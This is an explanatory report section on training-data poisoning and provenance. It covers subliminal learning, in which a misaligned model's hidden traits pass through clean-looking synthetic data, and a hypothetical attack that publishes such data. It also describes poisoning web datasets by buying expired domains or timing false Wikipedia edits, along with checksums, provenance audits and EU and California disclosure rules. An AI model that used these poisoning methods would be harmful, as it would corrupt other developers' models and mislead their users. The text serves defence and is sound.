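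*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. LoRA is popular because it takes less computing power than updating every parameter. If the paper is right, a developer who updates all of a language model's parameters faces less risk from subliminal learning. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA also explains the results with GPT models. LoRA can't explain every case, because Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect with ordinary training in a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

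### Conversations written by other models

Developers often have one model write example conversations for training another, because this is faster and cheaper than paying people. The new chatbot may copy visible faults in the conversations, such as flattery or a false claim about a medicine. A filter or a careful reader can catch some of these. But conversations with no visible faults can still be unsafe to train on if the model that wrote them has a bad trait and both models were built from the same starting model. This effect is called subliminal learning.

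That combination is common within a company. For example, Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, so any training conversations K3 wrote would have come from a model with the same starting point. A model pretrained from scratch is safer in this respect, even if its predecessor wrote some of its training text. It can still learn the predecessor's visible habits.

An outsider could also exploit the effect. Suppose someone fine-tunes a popular open model to be malicious, has it write 10,000 correct answers to arithmetic questions, and publishes them as a free training set. Anyone who fine-tunes the same open model on these answers might make it slightly malicious too. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the problem, because the answers are right. No one has reported such an attack, and the evidence on paraphrasing suggests it would be fragile.

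The simplest precaution is to test the model that will write the conversations before using it, and reject it if it misbehaves on any subject. A developer who needs a model to rewrite bad answers, as Epifano and Optimus did, can choose one from a different family from the chatbot. Using a different family should block most hidden transfer, but the rewriting model needs testing too, since its visible faults can still pass to the chatbot. Letting a chatbot correct its own training data is the riskiest choice, because the model that writes the corrections and the model trained on them then have the same starting point and the same faults.

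In Google DeepMind's experiment on Gemini models, new answers from other models removed habits that deletion had left in place. This also supports changing which model writes the answers. It doesn't prove subliminal learning, since the original answers may have contained visible traces of the habits.

A developer can check a batch of conversations directly by fine-tuning two copies of the chatbot. One copy learns from the new conversations, and the other learns from a trusted model's answers to the same prompts. The developer then asks both copies the same questions on subjects that the conversations never mention. About 100 answers from each copy would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one Cloud and colleagues found for misalignment (10% versus 1%), but detecting a smaller difference would take far more.

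## Tracing where training data came from: audits, checksums and disclosure laws

A developer can choose a carefully checked dataset and still train a chatbot on different content, because some datasets are only lists of web addresses. Anyone who uses one has to download the contents again, perhaps years after its compilers looked at them. By then some of the websites have closed and their domain names are for sale. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a dataset an attacker could control by buying these domains.

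### Buying part of a dataset

Some training datasets pair the web address of a picture with a caption. Whoever owns the address can change the picture but not the caption, which is stored in the dataset. Suppose one entry links to a photograph captioned "edible chanterelles". If the website's owner lets the domain lapse, someone else can buy it and replace the photograph with one of a poisonous mushroom. Anyone who downloads the pictures after that gets the new one with the old caption, and a chatbot trained on the pair may learn to call the poisonous mushroom edible.

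In LAION-400M, a 2021 list of about 400 million pictures, 0.71% of the pictures were on expired domains. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the list, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. COYO-700M, a newer list, took nearly a year to collect. By the day it came out, an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues bought a few of these domains and in six months recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server only returned an error message. To test the damage, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

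They found no evidence that anyone had actually done this. The most suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

Ordinary web text is less exposed to this attack. Common Crawl stores the pages it visits, so selling a domain later doesn't change the copies that developers download. The new owner's text can still get into the next crawl.

### What a checksum catches

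A checksum, or hash, is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, gives every file a code of 64 characters. The code for the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25. SHA-256 is designed so that no one can feasibly make a different file with the same code.

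To protect a list of addresses, its compilers calculate the code $H(x)$ for each file $x$ when they vet it, and publish the code next to the address. Someone who later downloads a file $x'$ from that address keeps it only if

$$H(x') = H(x)$$

The result depends on what has happened to the page.

| History of the page | Codes match? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing has changed | Yes | Good page kept |
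| A new owner replaced the text | No | Bad page rejected |
| The owner corrected a spelling mistake | No | Good page lost |
| The page was false from the start | Yes | Bad page kept |

Harmless changes are common because websites often resize or re-encode pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset with 3.3 million pictures. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums. Rejecting every mismatch would have thrown away 1.8 million files, probably almost all of them harmless.

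A perceptual hash ignores small changes of this kind, but an attacker can design a picture to fool it. A compromise is to treat a mismatch as a reason to look closer. To search for real attacks, the researchers looked for domains where both the pictures and the owner had changed. Only one domain with more than ten pictures in the 2018 dataset met both conditions. An attacker who bought many small domains could escape such a search.

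Checksums also help only if somebody compares them. Two older collections of faces had published checksums, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the compilers, six datasets published SHA-256 checksums for their pictures, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download program. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had no checksums.

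### Wikipedia at the wrong moment

A false Wikipedia article can pass a checksum. Many developers train on complete copies of the English Wikipedia, which are made on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying programs go through the articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. An attacker could insert a falsehood just before then. Volunteers might remove it from the live article an hour later, but the copy would still contain it, and the copy's checksum would match.

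The researchers estimated, without editing anything, that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles this way, though limits on editing speed would reduce that figure. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and datasets in those languages tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted in stored web pages would pass a checksum for the same reason, if an attacker posted them before the crawl.

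The remedy here is a change in timing. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and volunteers took 2.5 hours to remove a false edit, the chance that the edit was in place at the right moment would be

$$\frac{2.5}{24} \approx 10\%$$

Wikipedia could also hold each copy back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors would catch 90% of vandalism with a one-day wait, compared with 50% with a five-minute wait. Neither change helps with a falsehood that no editor notices.

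An attacker who can alter a dataset's list may also be able to alter the checksums. A digital signature protects against this. The dataset's compiler signs the list with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that it hasn't changed since. A dishonest compiler could still sign different lists for different people, so Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of addresses, captions and checksums that lets users confirm they all received the same list.

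### Fine-tuning data with missing labels

A checksum can show that a file matches the one its compilers published, but not where they got the data. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the origins of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections, including several sets of chatbot conversations.

The researchers began with licences, the terms on which people may use the data. Three websites that host or catalogue datasets listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. By reading papers and project pages, the researchers cut the missing share to 31%. One common mistake was to label a dataset with the licence for the project's computer code instead of the licence for its data.

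The audit also classed 16% to 29% of the labels, depending on the site, as too permissive. This overstates the problem, because it includes unlabelled datasets whose real licence turned out to be restrictive. On Hugging Face, the largest of these sites for AI datasets, the figure was 27%, but only about 7% of datasets had a label that allowed commercial use when the real licence did not.

Missing sources are more worrying than wrong licences, which are a legal problem and don't make a chatbot's answers harmful. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to find out where the text came from, but for 7% of the datasets, or about 130, they could describe the source only as "undisclosed web". A developer who uses one of these datasets can't tell whether the text came from a hospital's website or from a forum full of guesses. Mahari and colleagues explain that sources often get lost when people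 combine datasets and publish them again under a new name.

Licences can also hint at which company's model wrote a dataset. About 46% of the datasets with non-commercial or academic-only terms were synthetic, compared with 13% of those open to commercial use. Many of the synthetic datasets came from OpenAI's models, whose terms forbid using the output to build competing products. If someone republishes such a dataset without its terms, the next user may not realise that a model wrote it.

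### What the record should contain

Mahari and colleagues recorded each dataset's creators, original sources, licences, languages, topics and date. Their software turns this information into a "data provenance card", and a developer who merges several datasets can join their cards. The faults in earlier cases suggest other entries the card could include.

| What to record | Fault it could help find |
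| --- | --- |
| Address, download date and checksum | A page that changed after vetting |
| The person or company that supplied each example | Fifty planted conversations from one contributor |
| Who wrote private messages and what they agreed to | Use without consent, as with Luda |
| The question that raters answered | "Less harmful than the other reply" mistaken for "safe" |
| The model that wrote any synthetic text, and the model it was built from | Bad habits or hidden traits that the writer passes on |
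| Each later change and who or what made it | New errors from automatic rewriting |

The entry for synthetic text needs to name both the model that wrote it and the base model that writer was built from, because hidden traits pass mainly between models with the same starting point. If someone fine-tunes a popular open model and renames it, a developer can't tell from the new name alone whether it is related to the chatbot being trained.

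Records of where training data came from are most useful when attached to individual examples. Suppose a developer mixes recipes from ten suppliers and later learns that one supplier's fish recipes are poisonous. If every recipe is labeled with its supplier, the developer can find and correct the bad ones in minutes. A single description of the whole mixture wouldn't show which recipes came from that supplier, so someone would have to read them all.

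### The European summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is free and open. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the requirement took effect, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

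Companies were slow to publish the required summaries of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four in a January 2026 search, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. It found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. On the day enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that even published summaries were very hard to find. The lab has since found 80, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied.

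Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents on up to 242 points, such as whether an answer was clear and complete. Apertus, a family of Swiss models, scored 93% for transparency, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33%. Microsoft answered a question about training on public data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

A company gets a high grade for filling in the form well, but a well-completed form can still leave out a lot. The form, set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), has three ranges for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, "more than 10 trillion", is just the top range.

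### What the summary would miss

In the summary, a company must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. The list would not reveal that a domain had been resold, because the name stays the same, or that somebody had planted comments under a newspaper's articles. It covers only pages that the company or its contractors collected. If the text came from Common Crawl, the company can name Common Crawl and leave out the websites in it.

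Small datasets can also go undisclosed. A company must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. Suppose a company trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, which puts the threshold at 300 billion tokens. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 conversations with 500 tokens each contains 5 million tokens, or 1/60,000 of the threshold. In experiments, far fewer than 10,000 examples have changed a chatbot's behaviour.

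The rules for synthetic data are more useful. If a company generates training text with a model that is on the market, it must name the model, and it must give some information about any unreleased models it used. An outsider could then see that a chatbot learned from its own predecessor. But if the company downloads synthetic conversations that someone else published, they count as a public dataset, and it doesn't have to name the model that wrote them. For example, if an attacker publishes correct arithmetic answers written by a malicious model, a company that trains on them doesn't have to name that model.

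The summaries could still help after a problem comes to light, because researchers who discover that a large public dataset is poisoned can look up which models were trained on it. The company must also state whether it trained on users' data and which of its services the data came from.

The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data. For other purposes, it can demand documents, examine models and order corrections, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

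### Stricter duties that start later

The AI Act has stricter rules on data for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their developers must document where the data came from and how they prepared it, look for biases that could harm people, and make the data as free of errors as possible. These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment was in force by 29 July 2026.

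The required search for bias could catch a recruitment chatbot that has learned to give men and women different advice. A developer who traced each file might also notice a resold domain, although the law doesn't specifically require checksums. But a chatbot for general conversation is not normally a high-risk system, so the rules wouldn't cover most of the chatbots in these cases.

### California and the security agencies

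California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to the public in the state to post a general description of their training data. The description must include the data's sources or owners, whether it contains personal information, when the developers collected it and whether they used synthetic data. The law also covers companies that substantially modify a system, for example by fine-tuning it.

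That makes it relevant to small fine-tuning sets, but a general description is unlikely to expose a few bad examples and would not reveal a resold domain or a false Wikipedia edit. A developer must disclose that it used synthetic data but doesn't have to name the model that generated it.

The NSA guide to data security addresses resold domains much more directly. It advises developers to track where data came from, verify checksums, and use digital signatures to confirm that changes came from someone they trust. A developer who followed this advice would reject a picture that a domain's new owner had swapped in. But the guide is voluntary, and checksums would still let through a malicious edit already in the copy of Wikipedia.

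### Secrecy and cost

Companies object that their choice of data is a trade secret, because a rival who knew the exact sources and proportions could copy years of work. The European Commission accepted much of this argument. Its form doesn't require companies to disclose the exact mixture, and they can describe a private dataset in general terms unless its name is already public.

Companies have a stronger case for keeping details secret from the public than from a regulator. On the day it releases a model, a company could give the regulator a checksum of its full data records and keep the records themselves private. If the model later caused harm, the regulator could demand the records and use the checksum to confirm that nobody had altered them since. Neither the EU's form nor California's law requires this.

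Publishing more detail can also help attackers. Carlini and colleagues used public lists of addresses to choose which domains to buy. Hiding the lists would make this harder but would also stop outsiders from finding bad pages. If each address is published with a checksum, people can inspect the list and easily detect a swapped file.

The other objection is that small companies don't have the resources to trace all the data they use. Mahari and colleagues needed legal experts and many volunteers to trace fewer than 2,000 datasets. The European Commission therefore lets smaller firms list only 5% of the domains they scraped, or 1,000 if that is fewer. For models released before August 2025, companies may leave out information that would be disproportionately hard to find, as long as they explain the gaps.

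Most of that expense comes from reconstructing records that nobody kept. A program can automatically save an address, a date and a checksum during a download at little cost. The early summaries also suggest that money is not the main obstacle. Apertus, a Swiss public project, earned the highest grades in January 2026, when the largest AI companies had published no summaries.
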